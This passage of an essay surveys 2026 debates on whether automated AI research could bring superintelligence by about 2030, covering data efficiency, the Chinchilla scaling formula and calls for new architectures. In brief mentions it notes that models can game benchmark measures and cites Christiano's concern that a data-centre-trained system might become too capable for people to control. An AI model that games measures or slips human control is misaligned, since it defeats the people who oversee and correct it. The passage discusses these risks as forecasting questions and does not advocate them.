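Patel's change of mind is the best documented. He had argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models learn far less efficiently than people. A person hears and reads roughly 200 million words before adulthood, while a leading model trains on at least 10 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he wrote that he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

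He still thought models were inefficient learners, but the year's mathematics convinced him that inefficient learners could probably automate AI research, a question his earlier essay had left open. METR's study of Anthropic also influenced him. Automated researchers might then find better ways of learning, so this weakness would not hold AI back for long.

Christiano gave similar reasons, citing hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic in about a month, and METR's finding. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already shortened his forecast because of recent events, and wrote that Christiano's interview added to this. Since the AI Futures Project also relied on METR, these changes of mind rest largely on the same evidence. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, all of them may have changed their views too much.

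In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that others are treating this possibility as the expected outcome. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) has become less comfortable with his earlier support for METR's conclusions. He points out that METR studied only how fast AI is automating AI research, so its report can't show that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every other field.

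Some moderate sceptics now see a substantial chance of rapid change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil estimates about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, although his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. They agree that either probability would justify serious planning.

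### From proofs to judgement

Patel's case depends on his claim that mathematicians value a proof largely for what it teaches them, while AI companies will use any method that produces a better model, even if nobody understands why it works. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. He adds that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

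Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of this but expects a different result. He thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on many chips. He expects experiments to become much easier, but doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". Charlie O'Neill, who works on model training at the company Baseten, similarly distinguishes improving a known measure from choosing a new direction. His example of a new direction, in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, is the decision to train a network to predict large amounts of text when DeepMind was pursuing general intelligence through games.

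Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, argued that most of the work is in defining a measure that models can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several, including pretraining loss and how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Both have already shown limits. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but wasn't more capable. The best models have mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but Patel says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job.

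In the most direct test so far, AI agents achieved only 15% of the gains from a human invention. That result supports the doubters, though AI judgement may improve as other skills have. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, thinks poor judgement still holds models back in research, but he expects AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years.

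### Physical understanding from the start, or later

LeCun thinks machines must understand the real world before they can reach human-level intelligence. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related argument about science, that AI needs to build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas or writes code. The results of 2026 count heavily against this claim for mathematics, but it is more plausible for designing an engine or a surgical tool. If automating AI research takes little physical understanding, though, AI could perhaps do that first and acquire the rest of the understanding later.

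Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that automated AI research could overcome a shortage of real-world data. AlphaZero's learning method could master both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Similarly, automated researchers in a data centre might design a method that learns as efficiently as people do, then apply it to the physical world. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would supply about 300 years of experience per occupation. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

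The essay also points out that human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah and turned out to work for string theory. That example shows a method developed in the physical world working on abstract problems, which is the reverse of what the essay needs to show. The transformer is a better precedent, since it was first used for text and later for images and robot control, although robots that use it still need many demonstrations. Forethought's stronger reply is that companies can test new methods on some physical tasks during development.

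Tom Reed doubts that a better learning method would be enough. He argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that slow interaction with the real world is the only one. A recording shows what a worker did, but not what would have happened if she had acted differently. Some lessons also take a fixed amount of time, so no learning method can reveal in four months how well a new kind of concrete survives ten winters.

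These delays would vary between fields. An AI might learn bookkeeping from recordings in weeks but need years of trials to improve a drug. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thinks that if no intelligence explosion has happened by 2036, the most likely reason will be the gap between simulation and reality. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely in a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. Both could be right, because an AI could be dangerous without being able to do every job.

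### Whether a different design is needed

The case for a new design doesn't rest only on physical understanding. Patel's earlier essay uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla to argue that making current models larger won't let them learn from as little data as people do:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. In a model that makes the best use of its computing power, the term with N is about 0.8 times as large as the term with D. In an infinitely large network, the N term would be zero, so the D term could be 1.8 times as large without raising the loss. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8, which Patel rounds to 10. A factor of 10 is far smaller than 50,000, though the formula describes only pretraining and doesn't rule out better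 methods of learning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Current models can take in new information within a conversation, but O'Neill says that after hundreds of small updates to their weights, they begin to lose abilities they learned earlier. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". Like LeCun, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop his alternative.

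O'Neill describes how the need for a new design could stop progress, because today's AI might be unable to invent its own replacement. Forethought expects companies to use huge numbers of AI researchers to search for new designs, but concedes that any new design will be harder for AI to work with at first, because people have written millions of pages about transformers and nothing yet about their successor.

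LeCun could be right about language models and superintelligence could still be near. If his company or Sutton's finds a design that learns as efficiently as a child, that design could run in existing data centres. Safety researchers would also have much less experience with it than with language models.
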